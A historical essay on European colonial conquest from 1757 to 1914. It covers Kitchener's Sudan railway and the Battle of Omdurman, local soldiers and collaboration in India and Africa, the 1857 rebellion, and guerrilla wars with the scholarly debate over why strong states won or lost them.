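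Egyptian troops already had machine guns, but the guns helped them little. In February 1884 about a thousand Mahdists attacked an Egyptian force of 3,500 near the wells of El Teb. Most of the soldiers threw down their rifles and ran. More than 2,300 of the force died, and the Mahdists captured its machine guns.

In March the Mahdists cut the telegraph to Khartoum and besieged the city. Britain's representative in Cairo wanted to send about 1,000 men at once on camels, but the army thought the plan impractical, and the government refused to send a full expedition until August. Sir Garnet Wolseley, who had burned Kumasi ten years earlier, then took an army up the Nile in hundreds of rowing boats, with Canadian boatmen to get them through the rapids. For the last stage he sent about 1,400 men across the desert on camels. At Abu Klea, on 17 January 1885, their hand-cranked Gardner machine gun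 jammed after about seventy rounds. Mahdists broke into the British square near the gun, and the British drove them out in hand-to-hand fighting. Two steamers came within sight of Khartoum on 28 January, but the city had fallen and Gordon had been killed two days earlier, after a siege of 317 days.

The British built railways for this war, but not soon enough or far enough to help Gordon. One reached Akasha, 86 miles up the Nile from the frontier post of Wadi Halfa, and another ran 20 miles inland from the Red Sea. According to Grace's Guide, the Mahdists destroyed the Akasha extension after the British withdrew, and the British abandoned the Red Sea line in 1885.

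### The desert railway

The reconquest began in 1896 under Sir Herbert Kitchener, the British commander of the Egyptian army. His opponent was the Khalifa Abdullahi, who had succeeded the Mahdi in 1885. Kitchener's first problem was the cataracts, stretches of rock and rapids that block the Nile. At the second cataract, 2,000 soldiers pulled on cables for an hour and a half to move each gunboat about a hundred yards.

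Once past the cataract, the gunboats could not always win by themselves. At Hafir, in September 1896, several thousand Mahdists fired on three gunboats from trenches, pits and the tops of palm trees. After two and a half hours, the boats' cannon and Maxims had failed to silence them. Kitchener then sent the boats past the position, under cover of eighteen field guns, to threaten the Mahdists' line of retreat, and the Mahdists left during the night.

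South of Wadi Halfa the Nile makes a huge bend with more cataracts. Kitchener decided to avoid the bend by building a railway straight across the desert to Abu Hamed, about 230 miles away. Railway engineers in England unanimously told him this was impossible in wartime. He gave the job to Percy Girouard, a young Canadian lieutenant in the Royal Engineers.

Work began on 1 January 1897, but Girouard's men had laid only forty miles by 8 May, when they finished another line and could work on the desert railway full-time. In July they stopped for almost three weeks, until a column marching along the river had taken Abu Hamed. The track reached Abu Hamed on 1 November. Not counting the stop, the men had averaged about 1.2 miles a day since May, and on their best day they laid three. A November 1897 newspaper held by the National Library of New Zealand gives a similar pace of a mile and a half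 a day with 2,000 men.

Each morning a train brought about 2,500 yards of rails and sleepers. The men unloaded enough for a hundred yards, spiked the rails to every second sleeper, and let the engine creep forward over the loose track while another gang finished the job behind it. A second train brought food and water at noon. The engines also had to haul their own water, which on the longest runs would have taken up a third of what a train could carry. Kitchener was lucky that the wells he had dug at two likely places both struck water, since eight deeper ones dug later were all dry.

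By July 1898 the railway reached the Atbara River, about 385 miles from Wadi Halfa. In December 1897, a box of biscuits had traveled 1,141 miles from Cairo to the front in ten stages, by train, boat and camel. At least 30 percent of every load went missing on one of the camel routes. Once trains ran to the Atbara, three months' stores arrived in less than a week. According to *Sudan Military Railroad*, the line cut the journey from Egypt from about eighteen days to one. It also carried three new gunboats in sections, which Kitchener's men assembled on the upper river.

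Each load of track came with poles and wire, so the telegraph advanced with the railway. It linked the workshops, the end of the line and the columns on the river, and Kitchener could move men and supplies without waiting for a messenger. Fast communication had already helped him in August 1896, when floods washed away more than twelve miles of an earlier railway. He used a telephone line that still worked to gather 5,000 men for the repairs, and trains were running again within a week.

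Churchill gives the cost of the whole war from 1896, in Egyptian pounds, each worth slightly more than a pound sterling:

| | Cost (£E) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1,181,372 | 50% |
| Telegraph | 21,825 | 1% |
| Gunboats | 154,934 | 7% |
| Other military spending | 996,223 | 42% |
| Total | 2,354,354 | 100% |

The railway figure covers about 500 miles of track, including the earlier line along the Nile, and works out to roughly £E2,400 a mile. Britain paid £800,000 of the total and Egypt paid the rest. Churchill concluded that "the Khalifa was conquered on the railway."

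### 2 September 1898

Kitchener reached the plain north of Omdurman, the Khalifa's capital, with 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers. They had 44 guns and 20 Maxims on land. Ten gunboats carried another 24 Maxims and either 36 guns, by Churchill's total, or 33, by his boat-by-boat list. The Khalifa had about 50,000 men. Most carried spears and swords, and those with rifles had older models and poor ammunition.

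Kitchener's army spent the night in a long curve with its back to the Nile, mostly behind a fence of thorn bushes. At a quarter to six, scouts including Churchill, a lieutenant attached to the 21st Lancers cavalry regiment, saw the Mahdists drawn up on a front almost five miles long. The Mahdists began to advance a few minutes later.

The Mahdists fired first, at about half past six, and their shells landed some fifty yards short of the fence. Four batteries answered at about 3,000 yards. When some 6,000 men came over a ridge 2,800 yards from the guns, about twenty shells hit them in the first minute. The British infantry began firing volleys at roughly 2,000 yards, and the Maxims opened fire at about the same distance or a little less. The rifles became so hot that the men had to swap them for the reserve companies' rifles. Several Maxims ran out of water, and their crews refilled them from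 the infantry's bottles. At the usual rate of water loss, each of these guns had probably fired 4,000 or 5,000 rounds.

By eight o'clock this first attack had failed, and more than 2,000 Mahdists were dead. Meanwhile, nearly 15,000 others had chased the Egyptian cavalry and Camel Corps into the hills to the north, where men on foot moved faster over the rocks than the camels. They had almost cut the Camel Corps off from the river when a gunboat stopped them at short range with Maxims, quick-firing guns and rifles. The cavalry then drew them three miles farther from the battle.

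Kitchener wanted to reach Omdurman before the Mahdists could return to defend it, and sent the 21st Lancers ahead to clear the way. The regiment charged what looked like a thin line of riflemen and found about 2,700 men waiting in a dry watercourse. It had fewer than 400 men, and in two minutes 70 of them were killed or wounded. The 21 who died made up almost half of the army's dead for the day. The regiment had given up its advantage in range by charging with lances and swords.

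At a quarter past nine the infantry was marching south, and a wide gap had opened between the last brigade and the rest. The Khalifa's reserve of 15,000 came out from behind a hill and attacked this brigade. Its commander, Hector MacDonald, had about 3,000 men, eighteen guns and eight Maxims. His guns opened fire at 1,200 yards. As this attack weakened, another large force came down from the hills to the north, and MacDonald moved his battalions one after another to face it. His men were down to about three cartridges each, and the nearest attackers were within a hundred yards, when a British battalion arrived and drove them back. At half past eleven Kitchener ordered the march on the city to resume.

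### Which weapons did the killing

Churchill reports 9,700 Mahdists killed and between 10,000 and 16,000 wounded. His figure of 482 for Kitchener's army includes the wounded. Oxford University Press' *Winston Churchill’s account of the Battle of Omdurman* puts the army's deaths at fewer than fifty, and the usual count is 48. The loss ratio is therefore:

9,700 ÷ 48 ≈ 202

About 200 Mahdists died for each of Kitchener's men killed, but not all of them died in the attacks. Kitchener's troops killed some of the wounded on the field, where men who seemed dead sometimes got up and fired. In the city they shot or bayoneted fighters who did not surrender at once.

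Nobody recorded which weapon killed each man, but the numbers of weapons give some idea of the Maxims' share. Firing at full speed, the 44 Maxims together could match the fire of about 2,600 riflemen, and Kitchener had roughly 20,000 infantry. More than half of the Maxims were on the gunboats, and the later fighting moved out of the gunboats' range.

The position of the bodies also suggests that the Maxims did not cause most of the deaths. Far from the fence, dead men lay in groups of five or six where shells had burst. At about 1,000 yards, where rifle fire began to take effect, there was a body about every ten yards. The bodies lay thickest from about 800 yards, where shell, rifle and Maxim fire combined. The attackers got no closer than about 800 yards to the British troops, who had magazine rifles, but came within 300 yards of the Sudanese battalions, which still had single-shot Martini-Henrys.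 Maxims supported both parts of the line, so the rifles probably account for much of the difference.

The Maxims mattered more in the defense of MacDonald's brigade. His Sudanese soldiers fired wildly, and Churchill thought the artillery and Maxims did more damage there than the rifles. Kitchener's army would probably have won without Maxims, but that brigade might have suffered badly.

### The Khalifa's choice of battle

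The Khalifa could have made these weapons less useful by attacking at night, as some of his commanders had urged. The British feared a night attack most, because in the dark they could not open fire beyond about 400 yards. By Churchill's estimate, the Mahdists in the northern hills moved at almost seven miles an hour, or about 200 yards a minute. At that pace, men attacking from 2,800 yards in daylight were under fire for fourteen minutes, but at night they would have been under fire for only two.

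The Khalifa could also have waited in Omdurman and made Kitchener fight from house to house. He had built forts at a gorge farther north, where the Nile narrows to 200 yards, but he left them empty. He did not use trenches either. In April, near the Atbara, about 12,000 Mahdists had waited behind trenches and a thorn fence for Kitchener's army to attack. They lost the battle and 3,000 men, but they killed or wounded 559 of the attackers. The 50,000 Mahdists who fought in the open at Omdurman inflicted fewer casualties.

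A prophecy of victory on that plain influenced the Khalifa's decision, but he also had a sensible plan. Part of his army would attack the fence. If that failed, the rest would stay hidden until the enemy marched off, then strike from two sides at once. Kitchener did march off too early, but the two attacks on MacDonald's brigade came one shortly after the other. Churchill thought the brigade's position would have been almost hopeless if they had come at the same time, though he still believed Kitchener would have won the battle, with heavier losses.

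Kennedy's claim that the outcome was "never in doubt" when Western armies could use such weapons in open country fits Omdurman fairly well. But fighting in open country was partly the Khalifa's choice, and the ratio of 200 to one resulted from that choice as well as the weapons.

### From Omdurman to Fashoda

Kitchener won at Omdurman but did not gain control of all Sudan. The Khalifa escaped to the southwest and kept several thousand followers together for almost fifteen months, until an Egyptian force under Sir Reginald Wingate killed him in November 1899.

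The new transport also gave Britain an advantage over France, another industrial power. In July 1898 a French expedition under Major Jean-Baptiste Marchand reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, after two years of travel from the Atlantic coast. Marchand had eight French officers and sergeants, 120 African soldiers and no artillery. Kitchener arrived seventeen days after Omdurman with five steamers, two Sudanese battalions, field guns and Maxims, but did not attack. France withdrew a few weeks later, mainly because it did not want a war with Britain and its navy, but Marchand could not have held Fashoda anyway.

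The British then extended the railway to Khartoum, which brought its length to 576 miles, according to Railway Wonders of the World. They could now send troops and supplies to the center of Sudan by train in any season.

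## Local soldiers and allies in colonial conquest, 1757–1914

Outside a few large wars, European governments sent few of their own troops to Asia and Africa and recruited the rest locally. For example, two-thirds of Kitchener's army at Omdurman came from Egypt and Sudan, and Marchand had fifteen African soldiers at Fashoda for every Frenchman.

The colonial powers also relied on local people to govern. In the late 1930s, barely 3,000 British, French and Belgian administrators ruled almost 90 million Africans, or about one for every 30,000 people, according to Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the ‘Thin White Line’*. Chiefs and other local authorities did most of the daily work of government.

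### The make-up of colonial armies

The East India Company hired a few Indian soldiers as early as 1686, but it began to arm and drill them in the European manner only during its wars with the French in the mid-eighteenth century. According to Herring in *Essays in History*, the Company turned to these soldiers, called sepoys, because they were easier to find than Europeans, cost much less, were used to the climate, and were less likely to fall ill.

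In early 1857 Britain had about 40,000 European soldiers in India. The three armies of Bengal, Madras and Bombay had about 232,000 Indian soldiers, or nearly six for each European. Including military police and local forces raises the ratio to almost eight to one. In 1845 the ratio was already between five and six to one, based on figures from the Victorian Web.

In West Africa the French relied on the Tirailleurs Sénégalais (Senegalese riflemen), a corps that Governor Louis Faidherbe founded in 1857. Nearly all the privates were African and nearly all the officers French. Despite the name, many of the men came from farther inland. A large share of the early recruits were slaves whose owners took the enlistment bonus. French columns also brought local auxiliaries, who fought for a share of the plunder.

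The Dutch used more Europeans, who made up roughly two-fifths of their army in the East Indies for much of the century. Many of these Europeans were Germans, Belgians or Swiss. Most of the other soldiers came from Java and the islands to its east. Between 1831 and 1872 the Dutch also shipped in about 3,000 men from the Gold Coast.

### Who paid

Indian taxpayers paid for the army in India, including its British regiments, and often for wars elsewhere. When Britain invaded Abyssinia in 1867, India continued to pay the ordinary wages of the troops it sent, while Britain covered the much larger extra costs. Britain contributed £5 million to the Afghan war of 1878–80, roughly a quarter of the total, and India paid the rest.

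Some British politicians disliked this arrangement. Viscount Cranborne, later prime minister as Lord Salisbury, objected in 1867 to treating India as "an English barrack in the Oriental seas." He thought that only the expense of small wars stopped governments from starting them. Much of what British taxpayers saved on conquest came from Indian revenue, although Headrick credits new weapons with making conquest cheap.

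The Dutch likewise made the East Indies pay for their army there. The colony's government earned large sums from coffee and sugar that it forced Javanese peasants to grow. The French government, by contrast, paid for most of the conquest of the western Sudan itself, sometimes after officers there had overspent their budgets.

### The Company and the Marathas

The Marathas were the East India Company's strongest rivals in India around 1800. They had several large states in the center and west of the country. The rulers of these states nominally followed the Peshwa, a hereditary chief minister at Poona, but two of them, Scindia and Holkar, were fighting each other for control of him.

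The Company used such rivalries by hiring out soldiers. An Indian ruler who signed a "subsidiary alliance" received a permanent force of Company sepoys, paid for it in cash or land, and gave up control of his foreign policy. *Cooperation and Empire*, by Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, notes that the Nizam of Hyderabad, a neighbor of the Marathas, would cooperate only if the British gave him troops to use against his Indian enemies. In 1798 he accepted 6,000 sepoys and dismissed his French-trained battalions. In 1800 he gave up territory to pay for the sepoys.

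In October 1802 Holkar defeated the combined armies of Scindia and the Peshwa, Baji Rao II, outside Poona. Baji Rao fled to the British. That December he agreed to take a Company force of 6,000 men and hand over land worth 2.6 million rupees a year. Scindia and the Raja of Nagpur went to war with the British over this treaty in 1803, but Holkar stayed out, and another Maratha ruler, the Gaekwad of Baroda, sided with the Company. By the time Holkar fought the British in 1804, Scindia and the Raja had made peace.

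The Company also tried to win over Scindia's officers, many of whom were European. It promised pay to British subjects who left his service, and one of them guided the troops who stormed his fortress at Aligarh. At Assaye, several thousand horsemen from Mysore and from friendly Maratha chiefs accompanied Arthur Wellesley's army.

The Company's allies were not always reliable. David (2001), in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*, reports that Baji Rao stayed in regular contact with its enemies throughout the war. In 1804 Holkar chased a Company column for weeks and nearly destroyed it, and cavalry that Scindia had lent to the column changed sides.

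Ordinary recruits mainly gained a steady income. For most of the nineteenth century a sepoy earned seven rupees a month and could expect a pension. A farm laborer in Faizabad, in the Bengal Army's main recruiting region, earned about four rupees even in the 1870s. Before the Company had conquered most of India, soldiers could also hope for plunder.

Few of these men would have thought they were betraying India. As David points out, someone from the Punjab in 1857 would not have called himself an Indian. Soldiering was a trade, and it was normal to change employers. One battalion of Bombay sepoys had 1,000 men when it arrived in Poona in July 1805 and fewer than 400 six months later.

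### Robinson's theory of collaboration

The British historian Ronald Robinson built a general theory from arrangements like these in his 1972 essay "Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism". He and John Gallagher had argued in 1953 that Britain often dominated other countries without annexing them. *Informal Empire*, an article on the history of that idea, explains that the theory used collaboration to account for how empire worked both with and without annexation.

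In Robinson's account, Europeans had to bargain with people who already had authority, such as kings, chiefs, landlords and merchants. They offered protection, trade, official posts or help against a rival, and expected taxes, labor and order in return. But a chief also had to keep the loyalty of his own followers. If the Europeans demanded too much of him, his people would stop obeying him and he would be useless as a partner. A colonial government that ran out of such partners had to leave or rule by force, which was far more expensive. Robinson explained the end of empire in the same way, although cooperation did not break down on a large scale until after 1914.

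Bührer and colleagues accept the core of the theory but think it focuses too much on elites and divides people too readily into colonizers and colonized. They also warn that many of these bargains were not voluntary. When cooperation failed, colonial governments usually tried to impose it by violence, and officials often used threats to obtain signed statements of consent. Military strength therefore affected the terms of the bargain even without fighting, because a chief who had heard what happened to his neighbor would settle for less.

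### MacDonald's networks

The American political scientist Paul MacDonald applied similar reasoning to conquest itself in *Networks of Domination* (2014), to ask why some conquests were quick and cheap while others ended in disaster. If superior weapons alone explained the outcomes, Europeans should have won easily almost everywhere.

MacDonald argues that conquest was easiest under two conditions. First, the Europeans already had close ties to local elites, for example through trade or diplomacy. Through these ties they learned whom they could trust, and years of honored agreements made their new promises more believable. Second, the local elites had few ties to one another, which made it hard for them to organize resistance. He tests this on British campaigns in India in 1798–1805, South Africa in 1842–54 and Nigeria in 1884–97. India fits well, since the Company had dealt with Indian courts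 and bankers for generations.

*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 6* (McAllister, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) includes critics' objections to MacDonald's book. Adria Lawrence points out that in South Africa and Nigeria the British seem to have found some of their allies during the conquest, so long-standing ties may not have been necessary. She adds that Europeans could create divisions as well as exploit them, as the French did in Morocco when they forced the sultan to give in to a bandit who had taken Europeans hostage.

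Peter Liberman objects that nearly half of all conquests of this kind since 1815 took place in the 1880s and 1890s, just as Europeans acquired much better rifles. It is hard to think of any change in social ties that happened everywhere in those two decades. He also notes that the British conquered the divided peoples of the Niger Delta despite having few ties there.

Michael Neiberg offers the Opium Wars as a counterexample, because Britain had few allies in China and won largely through better technology and organization. MacDonald replies that internal rebellions, above all the Taiping Rebellion, weakened the Qing. But the Taiping Rebellion began around 1850, so it can't explain China's defeat in 1842.

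Division among the defenders is the better supported of MacDonald's two conditions. His argument explains which places were easy to conquer better than it explains why so many fell late in the nineteenth century. New weapons are the more likely reason for the timing.

### The rebellion of 1857

An army of local soldiers could turn against its employer. In 1857 the Bengal Army was introducing the Enfield rifle, whose paper cartridges soldiers tore open with their teeth. A rumor spread that the cartridges were greased with cow and pig fat, which would have offended Hindus and Muslims. On 10 May three regiments mutinied at Meerut and marched to Delhi, where they proclaimed the Mughal emperor their ruler.

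Many historians regard the defense of religion as the main cause of the 1857 mutiny. David argues that the cartridges were largely a pretext, and that the soldiers were angrier about low pay, poor prospects of promotion and worsening relations with their officers. In 1805 an unhappy sepoy could look for another employer. By 1857 the Company had conquered or disarmed almost all the alternative employers, so sepoys could get a new one only by overthrowing the British and restoring an Indian ruler.

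The mutineers' behavior gives this view some support. Many regiments kept their ranks and discipline under their Indian officers. At Lucknow, these officers agreed to crown a new king only if the army could choose his chief minister and the soldiers received double pay. These demands don't rule out sincere religious fear, and David allows that many sepoys may have felt it.

By David's estimates, the Bengal Army's regular infantry of about 66,000 men divided as follows:

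| | Men | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mutinied | 36,750 | 55% |
| Disarmed or disbanded by the British | 23,840 | 36% |
| Stayed loyal | 5,750 | 9% |

In 1857 the British disarmed many Indian regiments that had not mutinied. News of the rising reached the Punjab by telegraph, and officers at Lahore disarmed four regiments on 13 May, three days after the mutiny at Meerut.

Other Indian soldiers then helped to save British rule. Almost all of the 12,700 men of the Punjab Irregular Force stayed loyal, as did most of the Sikh and Gurkha regiments. The British had conquered the Punjab only eight years earlier, using the Bengal Army, and many Punjabis disliked its soldiers. The Madras and Bombay armies mostly stayed loyal too. When the British stormed Delhi in September, well over half of their troops were Indian or Gurkha.

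The princes also mattered. The Scindia of 1857, a successor of the ruler who had fought at Assaye, had a British-officered force of more than 6,000 men, nearly all of whom mutinied. For four months he used promises and excuses to keep the mutineers at Gwalior, until the British had gathered enough troops to retake Delhi. The British agent at his court thought the whole character of the revolt would have changed if Scindia had joined it. Even so, Scindia may have been trying to stay on good terms with both sides. In a letter attributed to him from that November, he congratulates a rebel prince on driving out the English.

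Britain more than doubled its European force in India, from 43,000 before the rebellion to 98,000 by 1859, and charged the cost of the war to India. A royal commission under Jonathan Peel then recommended a permanent European force of 80,000. It wanted no more than two Indian soldiers for each European in Bengal and three in Madras and Bombay. These limits applied only to cavalry and infantry (Hansard, 1930). The commission wanted Europeans to control most of the artillery.

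Only eleven of the Bengal Army's 74 regular infantry regiments survived as regiments in the reorganized army, and the British recruited more heavily in the Punjab and Nepal. By the late 1880s they had about 150,000 Indian soldiers and 73,000 British ones in India, a ratio of roughly two to one.

### Local manpower and the industrial explanation

Local soldiers weaken the industrial explanation most in India before 1818, when Bengal's taxes paid for them and Indian craftsmen could make muskets like the ones they carried. In Africa after 1870, recruits depended much more on European factories. The rifles and cartridges of France's African troops, the tirailleurs, came from France by steamer. Samori Touré could raise as many soldiers as the French and trained some of them in European drill, but his smiths could not make enough cartridges. Industry made each local recruit more valuable to a European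 government than to an African ruler, but it did not create the supply of recruits or the rivalries that led neighboring chiefs to send auxiliaries.

Industry contributed more to winning battles than to controlling territory afterwards. Factories could supply rifles, but a government still needed, as much in 1900 as in 1800, people who knew which family owned which field and could persuade the owners to pay tax.

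After 1857 the British also used their control of weapons to guard against another mutiny. In the 1870s, when their own infantry in India received the Martini-Henry rifle, they gave Indian regiments the older Snider.

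## Guerrilla resistance to colonial armies, 1830–1914

A better rifle helps only against an enemy who comes within range. The Khalifa's army did so at Omdurman, but many other opponents of the colonial powers avoided open battle, either from the start or after their first defeats. They attacked supply columns and small posts, then scattered. Guerrilla wars in Algeria, West Africa, Sumatra, the Philippines and South Africa all ended in victory for the colonial power, but they lasted from about three years to more than thirty.

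### Leaders who avoided battle

In 1832 tribes in western Algeria chose Abd el-Kader, a young religious scholar, to lead them against the French, who had taken Algiers two years earlier. By 1837 he had done well enough for France to recognize his rule over much of the interior. He built a regular army, arms workshops and a line of inland forts. When the war resumed in 1839, the workshops and forts were fixed targets, and the French soon captured or destroyed most of them. Abd el-Kader then governed from a moving city of tents with perhaps 30,000 inhabitants. French cavalry captured most of it in 1843, but he continued to raid from Morocco.

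Samori Touré, who ruled an empire near the upper Niger, first fought the French in 1882. His men suffered heavily when they attacked French riflemen head-on, so he increasingly relied on ambushes. In 1892 a column of 1,300 riflemen and 3,000 porters marched into the center of his empire. Samori's men emptied the villages and burned the food in its path. He then moved his whole state several hundred miles east, into what is now northern Ivory Coast. The move gained him six years, but other Africans bore much of the burden, because he conquered the people already living there and sold captives to buy horses and guns.

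Samori's workshops moved with him. At least one of his smiths had learned the trade in the French arsenal at Saint-Louis, on the coast of Senegal, and the smiths copied single-shot and repeating French rifles by hand. By the early 1890s Samori had perhaps 6,000 modern rifles. His smiths made a dozen a week and would have needed almost ten years to make that many, so he must have imported most of them. They also made about 250 cartridges a day, which was only about fifteen a year for each rifle.

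The other three wars began with more conventional fighting. A Dutch expedition to Aceh, a sultanate at the northern tip of Sumatra, failed in April 1873 and lost its general. A second took the sultan's palace in January 1874, and the Dutch announced that they had annexed the country, but Acehnese chiefs and religious leaders continued the war. In the Philippines, Emilio Aguinaldo broke up his regular army into guerrilla bands in November 1899, after nine months of defeats by the Americans.

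The British captured Bloemfontein, the capital of one of the two Boer republics, in March 1900. The surviving Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. According to *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001), their faith in British decency was the deciding factor in favour of fighting on. A guerrilla leaves his farm and family in the enemy's hands, so his decision to fight depends partly on how he expects the enemy to treat them.

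These are rough figures for the five wars:

| War | Colonial troops | Deaths on the colonial side | Deaths on the other side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abd el-Kader, 1832–47 | 108,000 (1846) | about 96,000 in 1831–51, nearly all from disease | probably hundreds of thousands by 1875, including famine and disease | He surrendered |
| Samori, 1882–98 | 1,300 riflemen (1892) | no reliable total | no reliable total | The French captured him |
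| Aceh, 1873 to about 1914 | 8,500 (1873–74) | about 37,000, two-thirds of them forced laborers | 60,000–70,000 | The sultan surrendered in 1903, but fighting continued |
| Philippines, 1899–1902 | 70,000 (1900) | about 4,200 | about 20,000 fighters and perhaps 200,000 civilians | American rule |
| South Africa, 1899–1902 | 250,000 (1901) | about 22,000 | about 7,000 fighters and over 40,000 civilians | British annexation |

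The Boers had modern German rifles and shot well. Including deaths from disease, about three British soldiers died for every Boer fighter who died, whereas the loss ratio at Omdurman was about 200 to one in Britain's favor. The Boer War cost Britain more than £200 million, over eighty times the cost of the whole reconquest of Sudan.

### Columns, blockhouses and camps

General Thomas-Robert Bugeaud, who took command in Algeria in 1841, had fought Spanish guerrillas as a young officer under Napoleon. He replaced wagons and heavy guns with mules so that columns of a few thousand men could move quickly across rough country. The columns still seldom caught Abd el-Kader's horsemen, and instead attacked the tribes' food supply, driving off herds, burning crops and emptying underground grain stores. In 1845 a French colonel, Aimable Pélissier, lit fires at the mouths of caves where members of one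 tribe were sheltering, and killed at least 500 people.

The Dutch first tried a fixed defense. In 1884–85 they withdrew behind a half-circle of sixteen forts around Aceh's capital and linked the forts with a steam tram. The line protected the town but left the rest of the country to the guerrillas. The Dutch eventually succeeded with a corps of small patrols, first formed in 1890 and made up mostly of Indonesian soldiers. The patrols carried short rifles and swords, and they followed guerrilla bands into the hills without a long train of porters. In 1904 an expedition using this method killed about 2,900 people in the highlands, including more than 1,100 women and children.

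In South Africa, Lord Kitchener, the victor of Omdurman, had about ten soldiers for each Boer still in the field. His men burned some 30,000 farmhouses and put up about 8,000 blockhouses along 3,700 miles of railway and road, roughly one every 800 yards. Most were cheap drums made of two layers of corrugated iron with gravel packed between them, and barbed wire linked the blockhouses. Long lines of troops then tried to drive the Boers against the wire. In one drive in February 1902, about 9,000 men formed a line more than fifty miles long, but the Boer leader Christiaan de Wet broke through the cordon at night.

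The British moved the families from the burned farms into camps, where measles and typhoid spread quickly among hungry people in crowded tents. About 28,000 Boers died in the camps, most of them children. At least 14,000 black Africans died in separate camps. Arreguín-Toft writes that more Boers died in the camps than combatants died on both sides, but this is true only if one leaves out soldiers who died of disease. The British did not intend these deaths but could have prevented many of them. After a public outcry in Britain, officials improved the food, water and medical care, and by mid-1902 the death rate had fallen by more than 90 percent from its peak.

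American officers used a similar method in Batangas, south of Manila. In December 1901 General J. Franklin Bell ordered about 300,000 people into guarded zones, and his troops destroyed food and shelter outside them. By the time the main guerrilla leader there surrendered the following April, at least 8,000 people had died.

Methods like these were normal in colonial wars. Paul MacDonald's *Civilized Barbarism* (2023) examined 193 cases of a state fighting a colonial war between 1816 and 2003. The state targeted civilians in 76 percent of them, compared with 31 percent in wars between states. Colonial forces burned villages in 72 percent of cases, destroyed food in 45 percent and forcibly resettled people in 31 percent. They were more likely to target civilians when fighting guerrillas. An earlier study by Alexander Downes found civilian targeting in only 29 percent of a smaller set of colonial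 wars. MacDonald attributes the difference partly to newer histories that have uncovered abuses, so the percentages depend heavily on which histories a researcher uses.

### Callwell's advice

C. E. Callwell, a British artillery officer, published *Small Wars* in 1896, and it became the British army's best-known guide to fighting irregular opponents. He thought a regular army had the advantage in tactics but its opponents had the advantage in strategy. The army would usually win a battle, but it depended on a supply line, while its opponents could move freely and wait. He therefore advised commanders to seek battle as early as possible and to avoid a guerrilla war above almost everything else.

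An attack on the capital might make the enemy stand and fight. If there was no capital and no organized army, Callwell accepted that troops would have to seize cattle and burn villages, though he warned against driving people to desperation. Once a guerrilla war began, he recommended dividing the country into sections, each with fortified posts and a fast column. Like many officers of his time, he believed that "uncivilized" peoples respected boldness and took leniency for weakness. MacDonald finds that such beliefs helped colonial officers justify punishing whole communities.

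Callwell's main advice fits Omdurman well, but it was less helpful in Aceh or South Africa, where the enemy kept fighting after the army took the capital.

### Arreguín-Toft's study of unequal wars

Arreguín-Toft asks why weak sides sometimes win wars, and why they have done so more often over time. He draws his cases mainly from the Correlates of War project and measures a state's power as its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces. He halves the stronger side's figure, because a great power usually has commitments elsewhere, and includes the war if that side is still at least five times as powerful.

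He divides strategies into direct ones, which target the enemy's armed forces, and indirect ones, which target the enemy's will to fight. Guerrilla war is indirect, and so is "barbarism", his term for systematic violations of the laws of war, mainly attacks on civilians. He predicts that the strong side will win if both sides use the same approach, because nothing then offsets its advantage. If the approaches differ, he predicts that the war will drag on and the strong side will tend to give up.

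The strong side won 76 percent of wars in which both sides used the same approach, but only 37 percent of those in which their approaches differed. Wars lasted 2.7 years on average when the approaches matched and 4.9 years when they differed. The share of wars with differing approaches also rose over time. The win rates below come from his later book, as summarized in the French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013).

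| Period | Won by the strong side (%) | Fought with differing approaches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 88 | 6 |
| 1850–99 | 80 | 10 |
| 1900–49 | 65 | 16 |
| 1950–99 | 49 | 22 |

The two columns change in the expected directions, but strategies changed too little to explain much of the trend. If the strong side had always won 76 percent of wars of the first kind and 37 percent of the second, its overall win rate would have fallen only from about 74 percent in the first period to 67 percent in the last, but it actually fell by 39 percentage points. Something else must have made strong sides lose more often, even when the strategies favored them.

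The coding of strategies also leaves room for judgment. When strategies changed during a war, Arreguín-Toft classifies the war by its final phase. The South African war therefore counts as a case of the same approach, with British barbarism against Boer guerrillas, and supports his theory. But a losing army may change its methods until it finds one that works, so the final strategy is partly a result of how the war went.

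### Lyall and Wilson's study of insurgencies

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, object that Arreguín-Toft mixes guerrilla wars with conventional ones and that his simple comparisons don't control for other differences between wars. They include only insurgencies in which the rebels fought mainly as guerrillas and at least 1,000 people died in battle, with at least 100 casualties on each side. They coded each of the resulting 286 cases, from 1800 to 2005, as a win, draw or loss for the government or occupying power.

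Great powers won 81 percent of their wars against guerrillas before the First World War and 40 percent afterwards, while other states won 80 and 33 percent. Lyall and Wilson link the fall to how armies got their supplies. Nineteenth-century soldiers bought, demanded or stole food locally, often brutally, and in doing so they learned the language and who might help them. Later armies brought in food, fuel and spare parts from outside and travelled in vehicles, so they knew less about the local people and had more trouble telling guerrillas from everyone else.

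To test this, they divided the number of soldiers in each army by its number of armored vehicles and similar machines. After 1917, moving from the least to the most mechanized quarter of armies reduced the chance of winning by an estimated 50 percent, with a margin of error from 7 to 89 percent. After 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while other states won 41 of 103, but governments may be more likely to send helicopters to a war that is already difficult.

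The result for railways is similar but weaker. Armies used them in 22 of the 119 wars before 1918, and their estimated chance of winning was 18 percent lower, though the margin of error includes no effect. Kitchener's railway took his army to Omdurman, but in South Africa the Boers could attack hundreds of miles of track, and he needed thousands of men to guard it.

Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–04, one with ten soldiers per vehicle and the other with 68. The division with fewer vehicles made more patrols, mostly on foot, and gathered better information. But the other division's area included Saddam Hussein's birthplace, and Wilson had served as a planner in the more successful division. He and Lyall call the comparison suggestive, not definitive.

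Later work has made the case against mechanization look less certain. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines*, found no relationship between mechanization and the number of civilians killed in 1989–2016. If mechanized armies had poorer information, they should have killed more civilians by mistake. Van Wie, who studied American and British units in Iraq with Jacob Walden, argues that researchers should consider how commanders use their forces as well as how many vehicles they have.

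### MacDonald's criticism

In *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (2013), MacDonald looks for the origins of the decline in colonial warfare and rejects explanations based on how armies are organized or how motivated the rebels are. In his 2023 article, he complains that neither study treats colonial wars separately, though both data sets contain many of them.

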